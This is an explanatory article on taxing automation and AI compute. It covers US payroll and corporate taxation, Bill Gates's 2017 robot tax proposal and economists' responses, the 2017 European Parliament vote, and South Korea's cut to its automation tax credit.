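# The robot tax of 2017 and the compute tax of 2026

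## How are workers and machines taxed, and why would anyone tax machines more?

A robot tax is any tax meant to fall on machines that do work people used to do. A compute tax is a charge on the processing power, supplied by chips in data centers, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Proposals for either one start from the fact that the U.S. federal government collects most of its money from people's work and little from the machines and software that firms buy. If machines took over a large share of the work, the government's main source of revenue would shrink.

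A tax base is what a government taxes. The base of a sales tax is purchases, and the base of a property tax is the value of land and buildings. Revenue is the base multiplied by the rate, so officials have to be able to find and measure the base. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), "if you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble."

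### The taxes on a wage

The US federal government taxes an employee's wages in two ways. Employers withhold individual income tax from each paycheck, at rates that rise in steps with income. The payroll tax funds Social Security (public pensions and disability benefits) and part of Medicare (health insurance, mostly for people over 65). Employer and worker each owe 6.2 percent of the wage for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare, together 15.3 percent, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 751, Social Security and Medicare withholding rates*.

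An employer who pays a worker $60,000 a year also pays $4,590 in payroll tax, and the worker pays another $4,590 out of the salary. A single worker who claims only the standard deduction also owes about $5,000 in federal income tax. In total, the employer spends $64,590, the worker keeps a little over $50,000, and the federal government receives about $14,200. Most states collect their own income tax too.

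The Social Security part applies only to the first $184,500 of wages in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026* (2025), so an employee pays at most $11,439, which the employer matches. Medicare tax has no ceiling, and Florida Atlantic University's *Employee Tax Guidelines* list an extra 0.9 percent that only the worker pays on wages above $200,000. On a $300,000 salary, the combined payroll tax is about $32,500, or less than 11 percent. The government therefore loses less payroll tax per dollar of salary when a highly paid job disappears than when a factory job does, though it loses more income tax.

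Congress split the payroll tax evenly between employer and worker, but that split does not determine who ends up bearing the tax, which economists call its incidence. Fuel companies send in the gasoline tax, but drivers bear most of it through higher prices. Many economists think workers bear much of the employer's half of the payroll tax, because employers offer lower wages than they would without it. It is also uncertain who would bear a tax on machines. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a think tank generally skeptical of new taxes, told Bloomberg Government that consumers would end up paying a new tax on AI.

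### The taxes on a machine

Nobody owes payroll tax on a machine. A firm that buys a robot arm, a server or a software license pays nothing into Social Security for the work it does. The purchase enters the tax system through the firm's profit instead. A corporation pays federal tax, at 21 percent since 2018, on its revenue minus its costs, and the machine is one of the costs. (Many smaller businesses pay no corporate tax, and their owners pay individual income tax on the profit.)

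Tax law sets when a firm may deduct the cost of a machine. Under depreciation, the traditional method, the firm spreads the deduction over the years the machine takes to wear out. For a $100,000 machine with a five-year life, it might deduct $20,000 a year. Under expensing, also called 100 percent bonus depreciation, the firm deducts the whole $100,000 in the year it buys the machine. The total deduction is the same either way, but expensing lowers the firm's taxes sooner. Because money now is worth more than money later, this works rather like an interest-free loan from the Treasury.

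Congress made these deductions more generous in a 2025 budget law, and corporate tax receipts soon fell. According to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026), receipts were $197 billion in the first seven months of the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, down from $255 billion a year earlier. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Trump’s $200 billion tariff hit swells budget deficit to $2.1 trillion* that the drop had reached $89 billion, or 23 percent, after ten months. Corporate income was rising at the time, and CBO attributed the drop to the larger deductions for investment.

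The tax that remains on a machine after expensing depends on how profitable the machine is. Economists divide profit into the normal return and rent. The normal return is the profit needed to make an investment worthwhile. Someone who buys a food truck, for example, wants to earn at least what the same money would have earned in a safe bond, plus something for the risk. Rent is any profit above that, such as the extra money the truck makes because its owner holds the only permit to sell outside the stadium. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *The future of tax policy* that a government can tax rents without distorting investment decisions, since the owner would have invested anyway.

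Expensing confines the corporate tax to rent, the part of a return above the normal return. Suppose the normal return is 10 percent and a profitable firm buys a machine for $100,000. Deducting the full price cuts the firm's tax bill by $21,000, so it has put in $79,000 of its own money. A year later the machine has brought in $110,000 and is worn out. The firm pays 21 percent of that, or $23,100, in tax and keeps $86,900, which is exactly 10 percent more than it put in and the same return it would have earned without the tax. In effect, the Treasury pays 21 percent of the price and receives 21 percent of the proceeds, so it gains only if the machine earns more than the normal return.

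Employers also deduct wages in the year they pay them. With full expensing, the corporate tax therefore treats $60,000 spent on a worker the same as $60,000 spent on a machine. But wages are also subject to payroll tax and the worker's income tax, which have no equivalent for the machine itself. The price of a machine does, though, become income for the people who built it, who pay tax on their wages, and for the builder's shareholders. Even allowing for this, economists generally estimate that the overall tax rate is higher on labor than on equipment and software.

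AI adds a complication because a firm that uses it often buys no machine. The firm pays for a subscription or pays by the token, the unit of text that AI models process and produce, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. It deducts this bill at once, as it would its electricity bill. The machines sit in someone else's data center and supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

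A firm's spending on tokens also differs, for tax purposes, from a household's. Something businesses buy in order to make other things is an intermediate input. Flour is an intermediate input when a bakery buys it and a final purchase when a family buys it for pancakes. If a government taxes the bakery's flour and then taxes the bread, the customer pays tax on a tax, and the problem grows with every stage of production. Korinek and Lockwood want any token tax to apply to consumer chatbots and to exempt AI that firms use in manufacturing or research. They class taxes on robots and on compute as taxes on productive capital, and advise against both for now. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.)

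### Where federal revenue comes from

In February, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projected about $1.8 trillion of payroll tax and $404 billion of corporate income tax for fiscal 2026. The year has since ended, and the government collected a record $5.40 trillion in total, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The Joint Economic Committee of Congress has compiled the Treasury's figures for these collections.

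| Source of revenue, fiscal 2026 | Projection by CBO, February 2026 ($ billion) | Actual, from the Joint Economic Committee ($ billion) | Share of actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2,751 | 2,846 | 52.7% |
| Payroll taxes | 1,826 | 1,812 | 33.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 404 | 381 | 7.1% |
| Customs duties | 418 | 173 | 3.2% |
| Other | 197 | 191 | 3.5% |
| Total | 5,596 | 5,403 | 100% |

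Customs duties missed the forecast by a wide margin because the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs and the government had to issue refunds. Other revenue was close to the forecast. Payroll taxes brought in nearly five times as much as the corporate tax, which had raised $452 billion the year before.

People pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains and the profits of businesses they own, as well as on income from work. Korinek and Lockwood adjust for this with 2023 data. Payroll taxes were then about 36 percent of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49 percent, with roughly a fifth of the income tax coming from business and investment income. The other four fifths was about 39 percent of federal revenue, and adding payroll taxes brings the share from labor to about 75 percent. This counts retirement income as labor income, which is reasonable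 if a pension is deferred pay. If the one-fifth share still holds, the same calculation with the 2026 figures gives 76 percent.

The US federal government has no broad consumption tax. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, which businesses collect at each stage of production and consumers normally pay through higher prices. Its revenue holds up when income shifts from wages to profits, as long as someone keeps spending. The nearest US equivalent is the sales tax, which the states collect.

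CBO, however, expects wages to hold steady as a share of GDP. It put wages and salaries at 42.0 percent of GDP in 2026 and forecasts 42.1 percent for 2031 to 2036, while domestic corporate profits fall from 11.1 percent to 10.0 percent. Anyone who wants a new tax because AI will erode the wage base is assuming that this forecast is wrong. It may be, given how fast AI has moved since February.

### Two aims

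People who propose a tax on automation want it to raise money, to slow the adoption of machines, or both.

The $60,000 worker illustrates the revenue argument for taxing machines more. Suppose her employer replaces her with software that costs $40,000 a year. The firm saves $24,590 and, at 21 percent, pays about $5,200 more in corporate tax. The government loses the $14,200 it collected on her wage, so its revenue falls by about $9,000 a year, before counting any taxes paid by the software company and its staff. It may also have to pay for unemployment benefits or retraining. If she soon finds another job at the same pay, the loss disappears and the government comes out ahead. The effect on revenue therefore depends largely on how long displaced workers stay out of work, or how far their pay falls when they return. Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government that he does not expect AI to displace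 so many people so quickly that existing taxes on income and consumption would be inadequate.

The second aim is to give workers and schools more time to adjust. A tax makes the machine more expensive relative to the worker, so some firms will delay the switch. How many do so depends on how much each stands to save. In the example, a charge of $10,000 a year on the software would not stop the firm from replacing the worker, because it would still be $14,590 better off before corporate tax. The charge would change the decision only where the saving was under $10,000 before the charge.

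Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that a tax on the use of robots would both "temporarily slow down the spread of automation" and fund help for people who lose their jobs to it, as Powers recounts in *Would Bill Gates’s proposed robot tax help workers?* The two aims can conflict, since a firm that decides not to buy a machine because of the tax pays no tax on it.

In February 2017 Gates proposed that when a robot does a human worker's job, the government should tax the robot at a similar level to the worker. In 2026 the American debate shifted to taxing the computing that AI runs on, with proposals to charge for the compute itself or for the tokens that AI models process.

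## What did Bill Gates propose in 2017, and how did economists answer?

On February 17, 2017, the business news site Quartz published an interview in which its editor in chief, Kevin Delaney, asked Gates about taxing the installation of robots in factories to fund retraining for displaced workers. The European Parliament had voted down a similar tax the day before. Gates liked the idea, but most of the economists who replied over the next month did not.

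### The interview

Gates gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work. The government collects income tax and Social Security tax on that income, he said, and if a robot does the same thing, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (transcript in Delaney 2017, *Bill Gates*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Is it time for a robot tax?*, he said some of the money could come from "profits that are generated by the labor-saving efficiency there" and some "directly in some type of robot tax."

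Gates wanted the freed workers to move into jobs that need human empathy and are short of workers, such as looking after the elderly, teaching smaller classes, and helping children with special needs. He thought society would be better off if they did, but "you can't just give up that income tax," he said, because it helps pay for workers like these. He thought governments would have to organize the shift because much of the extra labor should go to helping people with low incomes, which he did not think businesses could manage.

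When Delaney asked whether a tax could avoid discouraging innovation, Gates said that if people see the arrival of robots as a net loss, a government should be willing to raise taxes and slow adoption "somewhat" while it finds out which communities suffer most and which transition programs work. He expected machines to become good enough at warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at roughly the same time, within 20 years. He also worried that the public would come to fear innovation, and thought a tax was better than a ban.

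Gates gave no rate or method of collection, as CBS News' *The backlash against Bill Gates' call for a robot tax* points out. He also did not define a robot. He brought up self-ordering at restaurants and asked, "what do you call that?" He did not say whether the tax would stop once the displaced worker found another job, or whether a new factory that had never employed anyone would owe it.

### The tax on $50,000 of work

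If the $50,000 is the worker's salary, the worker and employer each owe $3,825 in payroll tax, or $7,650 together. A single worker with only the standard deduction also owes about $3,800 in federal income tax under 2026 rules. A robot taxed at a similar level would therefore cost its owner about $11,500 a year on top of its price and upkeep.

Part of that money would come from the existing corporate tax on the firm's extra profit, the first of Gates's two sources. If the robot costs $30,000 a year, the firm saves $23,825 and, at 21 percent, owes about $5,000 more in corporate tax. That leaves about $6,500 for a direct robot tax to raise, or somewhat more if the firm can deduct the charge. The corporate rate was still 35 percent when Gates spoke, so this source would have covered more of the gap then. But the extra profit may disappear if competitors install the same robot and cut their prices.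 Customers would then get the saving, and the direct tax would have to raise nearly the whole amount.

A tax of $11,500 per robot is small compared with what Gates wanted it to fund. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, Etzioni writes that home health and personal care aides earn a median of $34,900 a year. At that wage, it would take the tax on about three robots to pay one aide, assuming the government can spend all the revenue on new jobs. If the displaced factory worker stays unemployed, the government needs the same $11,500 to replace the tax she used to pay.

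Gates later gave more detail in an interview that aired in late September 2026. He proposed defining a "unit of labour" and charging the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a robot supplies it, according to *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (The News International, 2026). The tax on a $50,000 job would be $7,650.

### Which machines would count?

Lawrence Summers, a Harvard economist and former Treasury secretary, published the best-known reply, *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*, on March 5, 2017. He saw no reason to single out robots, since airport kiosks that print boarding passes, word processors and mobile banking also destroy jobs, and even vaccines leave less work for doctors. He doubted that experts could separate machines that replace labor from machines that make workers more productive, or that the Internal Revenue Service could administer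 the distinction. Noah Smith, an economics columnist, made a similar objection, according to *Taxing robots?* (2017), a review by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Often one machine both replaces labor and makes workers more productive. Washing machines put launderers out of work, Powers notes, but they also helped millions of women take paid jobs.

Gates's supporters could reply that tax law is full of imperfect distinctions and that a government could start with a short list of machines. A driverless truck, for example, is easy to recognize and count. But firms will prefer machines that are not on the list. Gates's unit of labor needs no list because it covers any machine that does the work, but someone has to decide how many units a word processor supplies. An office that bought one in 1985 might have let a typist go, or kept her and produced twice as many letters.

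Yanis Varoufakis, a former finance minister of Greece, considers how to calculate such a tax in *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis* (2017). He imagines a farmer, Luke, who replaces his harvester driver, Ken, with a robot called Nexus. Nexus earns nothing, so to charge income tax, the tax office would have to invent an income for the robot. The office could use Ken's last salary as a reference and charge Luke the taxes that Ken's job used to yield.

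Varoufakis finds three faults with this. The first is that Ken's pay would have changed over the years, and Luke and the tax office would argue endlessly about how much. If a $50,000 salary grew 3 percent a year, it would reach about $67,000 after a decade, and the payroll tax on it would rise from $7,650 to nearly $10,300. This problem is fairly easy to fix. Social Security already adjusts past earnings for the growth of average wages when it calculates pensions, and a tax office could adjust Ken's salary the same way.

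His second objection is harder to answer. Some robots will do jobs that no human ever held, so there is no salary on which to base the tax. A new farm that used robots from its first day would owe nothing, while Luke, its competitor, would owe $11,500 a year because he once employed someone. The government could use the typical wage for harvester drivers instead, but it would still have to guess how many drivers the new farm would have hired.

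Varoufakis's third, philosophical objection is that the harvester has displaced far more farm labor than Nexus has, yet nobody charges income tax on the harvester. He considers greater autonomy the only possible reason to treat the two differently, and does not think a robot without consciousness has that autonomy. Gates could instead distinguish them by timing, since the workers displaced by the harvester retired long ago. His case for a tax rests on many people losing their jobs at once, whether or not the machine thinks for itself.

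The other design is a one-time levy when Luke buys Nexus, much like the one Delaney had asked about. It doesn't require an imaginary salary. But Varoufakis argues that manufacturers would respond by building the robot into the harvester, and the tax office could not separate the robotic part from the rest of the machine. The government would then have to drop the levy or extend it to all capital goods, and he expected an uproar over the damage to productivity and competitiveness. A defender might accept the broader tax at a low rate, since many American counties already charge property tax on all kinds of business equipment. However, it would apply to tractors that make farmhands more productive as well as to robots that replace them.

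Two other commentators thought Gates's robot tax was in effect a tax on capital. Malcolm James, who teaches taxation at Cardiff Metropolitan University, told the Washington Examiner that it might help reverse a long shift away from taxing capital. According to Bruegel, Izabella Kaminska of the Financial Times found it strange that Gates would forget the usual arguments against higher corporate taxes just because the investment now looked like a person.

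### Growth, innovation and competition from abroad

Summers's second argument was that new technology benefits people other than its inventors. Driverless cars will probably be safer than human drivers, he wrote, and robots already help surgeons operate more precisely. Competitors copy good ideas, so inventors keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth. The standard advice is to subsidize activities that benefit people who don't pay for them, and Summers saw as much reason to subsidize innovative equipment as to tax it.

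A warehouse that installs its fiftieth identical robot isn't inventing anything, though, so a government could fund research while taxing the use of robots. This answer only partly works, because a tax on use shrinks the market for robots and so reduces the reward for designing them. Gates's better answer is that the tax system already favors robots over workers. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes an essay in which Gates contrasts the payroll tax on a new employee with the immediate write-off for a robot. Wages are also immediately deductible, so the robot's advantage comes from the payroll tax. A robot that costs $52,000 a year is more expensive than a $50,000 salary, but the firm still saves $1,825 by choosing the robot because it avoids its half of the payroll tax. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, endorsed the robot tax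 for this reason in August 2026, though he rejected Gates's newer proposal to tax AI tokens.

Summers's third argument, which he thought perhaps the most fundamental, was that a robot tax could reduce output. If 50 people can build robots that do the work of 100, a high enough tax would stop them, and the extra output would be lost. He wrote that it would surely be better to have the output and use other taxes and benefits to protect the displaced workers. He compared robots to foreign trade, which economists often describe as a technology for turning one good into another, and called the robot tax "protectionism against progress."

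The tax's effect depends heavily on its size. In Summers's example, a robot does a job for half what it costs to employ people. If employing our factory worker costs $53,825 a year, such a robot costs about $26,900, or about $38,400 with Gates's tax. The firm would still buy the robot, because it saves more than $15,000 a year. The tax would deter only purchases of robots that cost between roughly $42,300 and $53,800 a year before tax. A tax similar to the worker's would therefore do much less harm than Summers feared, but it would also slow automation much less than Gates hoped, because firms would still buy the robots that save them the most money.

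The comparison with trade can also support Gates's case. Economists said that the winners from trade could compensate the losers, but many of the losers concluded that they had not been compensated. Morris (2017) suggests in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* that badly managed automation could produce the same politics of walls and tariffs. Nine years later, in the essay that Pringle quotes, Gates answered the efficiency argument more directly. He wrote that his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that with so much innovation coming, society can give up some efficiency to keep people in work.

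Finally, Summers warned that taxes on technology would drive production abroad. He told Brancaccio (2017), in *Former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers says taxing robots makes no sense*, that resisting technology would fail even if every country did it, and that it made even less sense for one country competing with others. This is a serious problem for factories. If a firm in Ohio has to pay $11,500 a year for each robot and a firm in Ontario does not, the next plant may well go to Ontario. But most of the jobs Gates listed, such as cleaning hotel rooms and driving trucks, have to be done near the customer. A tax limited to robots doing those jobs would lose little of its base to other countries, although it would leave out robots that replace factory workers, as in Gates's own example.

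### Was automation destroying jobs?

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, thought Gates had the facts wrong. In *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) start with the textile industry. Between 1810 and 1910, machines took over 98 percent of the labor needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of American textile workers grew because cloth became cheap and each person used ten times as much. Further automation reduced employment only after demand was met in the middle of the twentieth century, and the number of cotton textile workers fell from 400,000 to 16,000.

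Bessen believed that demand for most services in 2017 was still far from satisfied. Cash machines had reduced the staff of an average city bank branch from 20 to 13, but cheaper branches led banks to open more of them, and the number of full-time-equivalent tellers rose by 2 percent a year after 2000. The number of cashiers also grew after bar code scanners arrived, as did the number of paralegals after software began to search legal documents. Outside manufacturing, industries that used more information technology added jobs 1 to 2 percent faster. He thought a robot tax would slow this growth. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, argued similarly to CBS News, calling the idea a tax on productivity growth and noting that the fast productivity growth of 1947 to 1973 and the late 1990s had mostly come with low unemployment and rising wages.

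The cloth example is weaker than it looks. Each yard took one fiftieth of the labor and each person used ten times as much cloth, so the labor needed per person fell to one fifth. Total employment could still grow because the US population rose almost thirteenfold over the century, which will not happen again. The number of bank tellers has also fallen since Bessen wrote, as customers moved to banking on their phones. Bessen did expect further job losses in manufacturing, warehouses and truck driving, the jobs Gates was most worried about, and he agreed that displaced workers would need money for retraining.

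Economists at the time had not settled whether robots reduce employment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in March 2017 that industrial robots had eliminated up to 670,000 American jobs between 1993 and 2007, according to the Washington Examiner. Powers cites work by Georg Graetz of Uppsala University that found no significant effect on total hours worked across countries. Both findings may be right, since robots can eliminate jobs in one town while national employment holds up. Gates had asked specifically about the communities where the impact was largest.

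### Other ways to help workers

All of the critics wanted displaced workers to get help. Summers proposed better education and retraining, wage subsidies for groups with severe employment problems, investment in infrastructure and perhaps direct public employment. Several of these are close to what Gates wanted to fund, but Summers did not want to tax robots to pay for them.

Smith preferred to make workers cheaper to hire rather than make robots more expensive. According to Bruegel, he saw low productivity growth and weak business investment as signs that firms were adopting technology too slowly, and he proposed subsidizing low-wage work by cutting payroll taxes. In the $50,000 example, removing the employer's half of the tax has the same effect on the firm's choice as a $3,825 tax on the robot, but it lowers government revenue instead of raising it. The cut would also have to cover millions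 of workers whose jobs robots don't threaten. Payroll taxes now bring in $1.8 trillion a year, so cutting them by a tenth would cost about $180 billion a year. Gates could object that this gives away the revenue he was trying to save. Smith also proposed spreading income from capital gains, dividends and land more widely, which would help with that problem.

In Marginal Revolution's *Should we tax robots* (2017), Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, asks whether a wage subsidy or a robot tax would leave more money with workers. He points out that employers can capture part of a wage subsidy. If the government adds $3,000 to a $25,000 wage and plenty of people want the job, the employer may cut the wage to $23,000 and still fill the job, so the worker gains $1,000 and the employer $2,000. A robot tax might do more for workers if it leads firms to buy far fewer robots, because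 firms would then compete for workers and bid up pay.

The result depends on elasticity, or how strongly buyers react to a change in price. Cowen thought a robot tax would compare best with a wage subsidy when demand for robots is elastic and demand for labor is not, because the subsidy would then mostly benefit employers who would have hired the same number of people anyway. He did not know whether those conditions held, and warned that firms might replace robots with energy and foreign production instead of American workers. He also expected the tax's advantage to shrink as robots became better substitutes for people, so a government that wanted one might have to act early, "precisely when it does not seem needed."

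Varoufakis wanted the public to receive part of the earnings from robots. Under his universal basic dividend, companies would put a fixed portion of the shares they issue when going public into a public trust, which would pay the dividends equally to all citizens. The tax office would not need to decide what counts as a robot, and everyone would gain if automation raised profits. Varoufakis (2024) renewed the proposal for AI in *A Tax on Robots?*, arguing that the public had helped build the technology with its data and taxes and had received no return.

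The dividend would work much like a tax, although Varoufakis presented it as "no new tax." If the trust owns 5 percent of Luke's farm and paid nothing for it, Luke gives up $5,000 of every $100,000 the farm pays out, just as he would under a 5 percent tax. The trust would also grow slowly if it received only newly issued shares. A supporter of Gates could welcome the dividend as a version of Gates's first source, profits, but still want more for Ken, who would get the same dividend as his neighbor who kept her job. Under Varoufakis's proposal, ordinary taxes would still pay for Ken's unemployment benefits and retraining.

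### Shiller's case for a modest tax

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, agreed with Gates that the idea was worth considering. In *Taxing robots?*, Shiller (2017) starts from the harm that job loss does to people other than the worker and the employer, which economists call an externality. He draws on Edmund Phelps, another Nobel laureate, who wrote that people need a "place in society" and that a whole community may suffer when many of its members cannot support a family through work. A firm deciding whether to buy a robot has no reason to consider that harm, but a tax would make it do so, at least roughly.

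Shiller answers the complaint about distortion by arguing that nearly every tax discourages something. The exception is a lump-sum tax, which charges everyone the same amount and would be too heavy for the poor. He cites a 1927 paper by Frank Ramsey, who argued that a government does the least damage by taxing all activities, at different rates. Shiller concludes that nobody should presume the right rate on robots is zero. He adds that activities that hurt others, such as drinking alcohol, may deserve a higher rate than Ramsey's. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, failed to stop people drinking, and went back to taxing it. However, Ramsey was writing about taxes on consumption, and economists have separate reasons for not taxing the equipment that firms use to produce things.

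Shiller also objects on political grounds to the standard advice to let output grow and then redistribute it. He says that higher taxes on top incomes usually come in wartime and do not last, and that many people, including some recipients, find handouts demeaning. A tax on robots might last longer because it does not appear to punish personal success, although it would fall partly on people who earn high incomes by replacing workers. Summers had assumed that governments would redistribute the extra output. If they won't, displaced workers may be better off with slightly lower total output and a reliable share of it.

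Shiller wanted the rate to be moderate and suggested that the tax could be temporary. The money would go to wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. If our factory worker moved to a $35,000 job and the insurance covered half of her loss, she would receive $7,500 a year, about what the payroll tax on her old job brought in. Firms that know when a temporary tax will end have a reason to delay buying robots until then. The delay would give workers time, as Gates wanted, but the tax would raise less money for the insurance.

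Shiller acknowledged that robots are hard to define but did not resolve the problem. His political forecast was also hard to reconcile with his own report that public reaction to the robot tax proposal in the European Parliament had been "overwhelmingly negative," with Gates the notable exception.

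## Why did the robot tax stall?

Politicians in Europe, South Korea and the United States took up versions of the robot tax between 2017 and 2020, and none of them enacted one. The European Parliament voted, by a margin of 14, against recommending a study of the tax. South Korea cut a subsidy for automation equipment, and newspapers called the cut the world's first robot tax. In the United States, a San Francisco supervisor and the mayor of New York campaigned for a robot tax while Congress made it cheaper to buy machines.

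### The vote in the European Parliament

Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, drafted a report on robots for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee. It covered research ethics, care robots and drones, and called for EU rules on liability, such as who should pay when a driverless car injures someone. An early draft also raised the possibility of making companies report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figure for taxes and social security contributions, according to Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes ‘civil law rules’ for robots*. Companies would have struggled to calculate that contribution. If a warehouse buys robots and its profit rises by €1 million, the gain comes partly from the robots, partly from the staff who run them, and perhaps partly from a good year for sales.

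The committee asked for less in the text it sent to the full European Parliament in January 2017. That text, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), warned that robots might take over much of people's work without creating enough new jobs, which would endanger pensions and social security "if the current basis of taxation is maintained." It called for the EU to examine a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to pay for supporting and retraining the unemployed. A separate clause called for a debate on whether tax and social systems could last, and on possibly introducing a general basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

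Even if members had approved both clauses, nobody would have owed any tax. The resolution was a recommendation to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and could decline if it gave reasons, as Prodhan reported for Reuters. Every national government would also have had to consent to an EU-wide tax.

The basic income caused much of the trouble. Reda (2017), a German member who sat with the Greens, wrote on the eve of the vote that conservatives wanted to delete the entire clause on tax and social systems because of the basic income. Delvaux asked for a rational debate, supported by expert studies, on a basic income and other ways of paying for it. According to the European Parliament's (2017) transcript, she did not want opponents to stop the debate before it started.

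The members voted clause by clause on February 16. The European Parliament's official minutes record the results (*Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r*, 2017, Polish edition).

| What members voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine a tax on robots' work or a fee for using them | 288 | 302 | 22 | Removed |
| Analyze how robots could affect social security systems | 582 | 34 | 4 | Kept |
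| Open a debate on tax and social systems, including a basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 | Removed |
| Warn that robotics may concentrate wealth in a few hands | 309 | 301 | 9 | Kept |
| The resolution as a whole | 396 | 123 | 85 | Adopted |

The European Parliament's own summary, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives a different final result, 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. In the minutes, those figures are for a separate vote on the word "strictly", which the liberal group had requested. The word appeared in a sentence about whether manufacturers and owners could be strictly liable for a robot's actions, meaning liable without proof of fault. That result is two lines above the final vote, so whoever wrote the summary probably copied the wrong line.

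After the vote, Delvaux blamed a "right-wing coalition" of liberals, the center-right European People's Party and the conservatives, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence*. The roll call supports her account. Only 18 members of those three groups voted to examine a robot tax (8 liberals, 7 from the People's Party and 3 conservatives), while 53 liberals voted against it. The Socialists, the Greens, nearly all of the far left and Italy's Five Star Movement voted in favor.

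Shiller described the public reaction as overwhelmingly negative, but the members were almost evenly divided. The clause would have passed if eight opponents had changed sides. It would also have passed, by 307 to 302, if the 19 members of the far-right group Europe of Nations and Freedom who abstained had supported it. Most of the 19 belonged to France's National Front. They did vote for the warning about concentrated wealth, which survived by eight votes.

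The robotics industry welcomed the outcome. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents manufacturers, told Reuters that a robot tax would have had "a very negative impact on competitiveness and employment." The federation pointed to Germany's car industry, which had many robots and many workers. The Robot Report, a trade publication, made a similar comparison across countries. Germany had 308 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers and lost 19 percent of its manufacturing jobs, while the United States had 196 and lost 33 percent over the same period. The United Kingdom had 70 and lost more than half.

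These figures make it hard to blame robots for most of the lost factory jobs, but they don't show that robots saved jobs. A country whose factories are winning orders will keep more workers and also buy more robots, and Germany's exporters were doing well for many other reasons. The comparison also leaves out what happened to the workers whom robots replaced, which concerned both Delvaux and Gates.

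### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea had long subsidized automation with a tax credit. A firm that bought equipment to raise its productivity could subtract part of the price from its corporate tax bill. A $1,000 credit lowers a firm's tax by $1,000, while a $1,000 deduction lowers it by only $210 at the American rate of 21 percent.

The credit was due to expire at the end of 2017. That August, Moon Jae-in's new government proposed extending it for two years and reducing it by up to 2 percentage points (Yoon, 2017, *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*). An industry source told Yoon that the change was not a direct tax on robots but a similar kind of policy. Foreign coverage tended to omit this qualification. Robohub, a robotics website, carried a story from the British newspaper The Telegraph about "what is being called the world’s first tax on robots."

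Accounts of the new rates conflict. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes robot taxes, writes that the credit for large firms fell from 7 percent to 3 percent. But according to *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun 2026), a dissertation by one of the economists who studied the reform, large and medium-sized firms each lost 2 percentage points and small firms kept their full credit. The old rates ranged from 3 percent for large firms to 7 percent for small ones, so the credit must have fallen from 3 to 1 percent for large firms and from 5 to 3 percent for medium-sized ones. ITIF's own president, Robert Atkinson, and his colleague Kim Se-jin give the same rates in *Don't tax the robot*, published in The Korea Times.

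For a large firm buying a $100,000 robot, the credit shrank from $3,000 to $1,000, which added a one-time cost of $2,000. Under Gates's proposal, a robot that replaced our $50,000 factory worker would have cost its owner about $11,500 more every year. The Korean government was still subsidizing automation after the cut.

### What happened to Korean robot purchases

The reform was still useful to economists because it raised the price of automation for some firms but not for others. In a 2025 discussion paper, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, Holtmann, Braun and colleagues used the reform to estimate how firms respond. They took the number of robots installed in each industry from the International Federation of Robotics and company accounts from Orbis, a commercial database.

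The method, difference in differences, compares how two groups change over time. Suppose an industry in Korea and the same industry in Japan each install 1,000 robots a year before the reform. If Japan's figure then rises to 1,100 and Korea's falls to 900, the method attributes the whole gap of 200 to the reform. It assumes that without the reform, Korea's figure would have risen as much as Japan's did.

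Korean industries installed 28 percent fewer robots relative to their Japanese counterparts after the reform, according to ITIF's summary of a paper by Holtmann and colleagues. They found the sharp decline in industries where many firms were large enough to lose part of the credit.

Firms short of cash responded by cutting their total investment, Braun writes, while the others moved money to more productive uses. She concludes that the credit had led firms to buy more automation equipment than made economic sense.

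The results on jobs are less clear. Braun and the paper's abstract both report that employment rose in the affected firms. ITIF reads the average effect as too small to distinguish from chance, and says that only firms with enough cash shifted money from automation to hiring. Some firms may have hired more people under either account, but neither shows that cutting the credit raised employment in Korea as a whole, since workers may have moved from one employer to another.

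The fall in robot installations is surprisingly large. Losing 2 points of credit made a robot about 2 percent more expensive, so the 28 percent drop implies that purchases fell roughly 14 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. Economists usually find that purchases of business equipment respond much less to price.

Part of the fall may be due to timing. The government announced its plan nearly five months before the lower credit took effect, and some firms probably hurried to buy robots before the deadline. Those purchases would have raised installations before the reform and lowered them afterward, even if firms bought almost as many robots in total. Some of the gap between the two countries may also reflect a boom in Japan, where factories installed about a fifth more robots in 2018 than in 2017.

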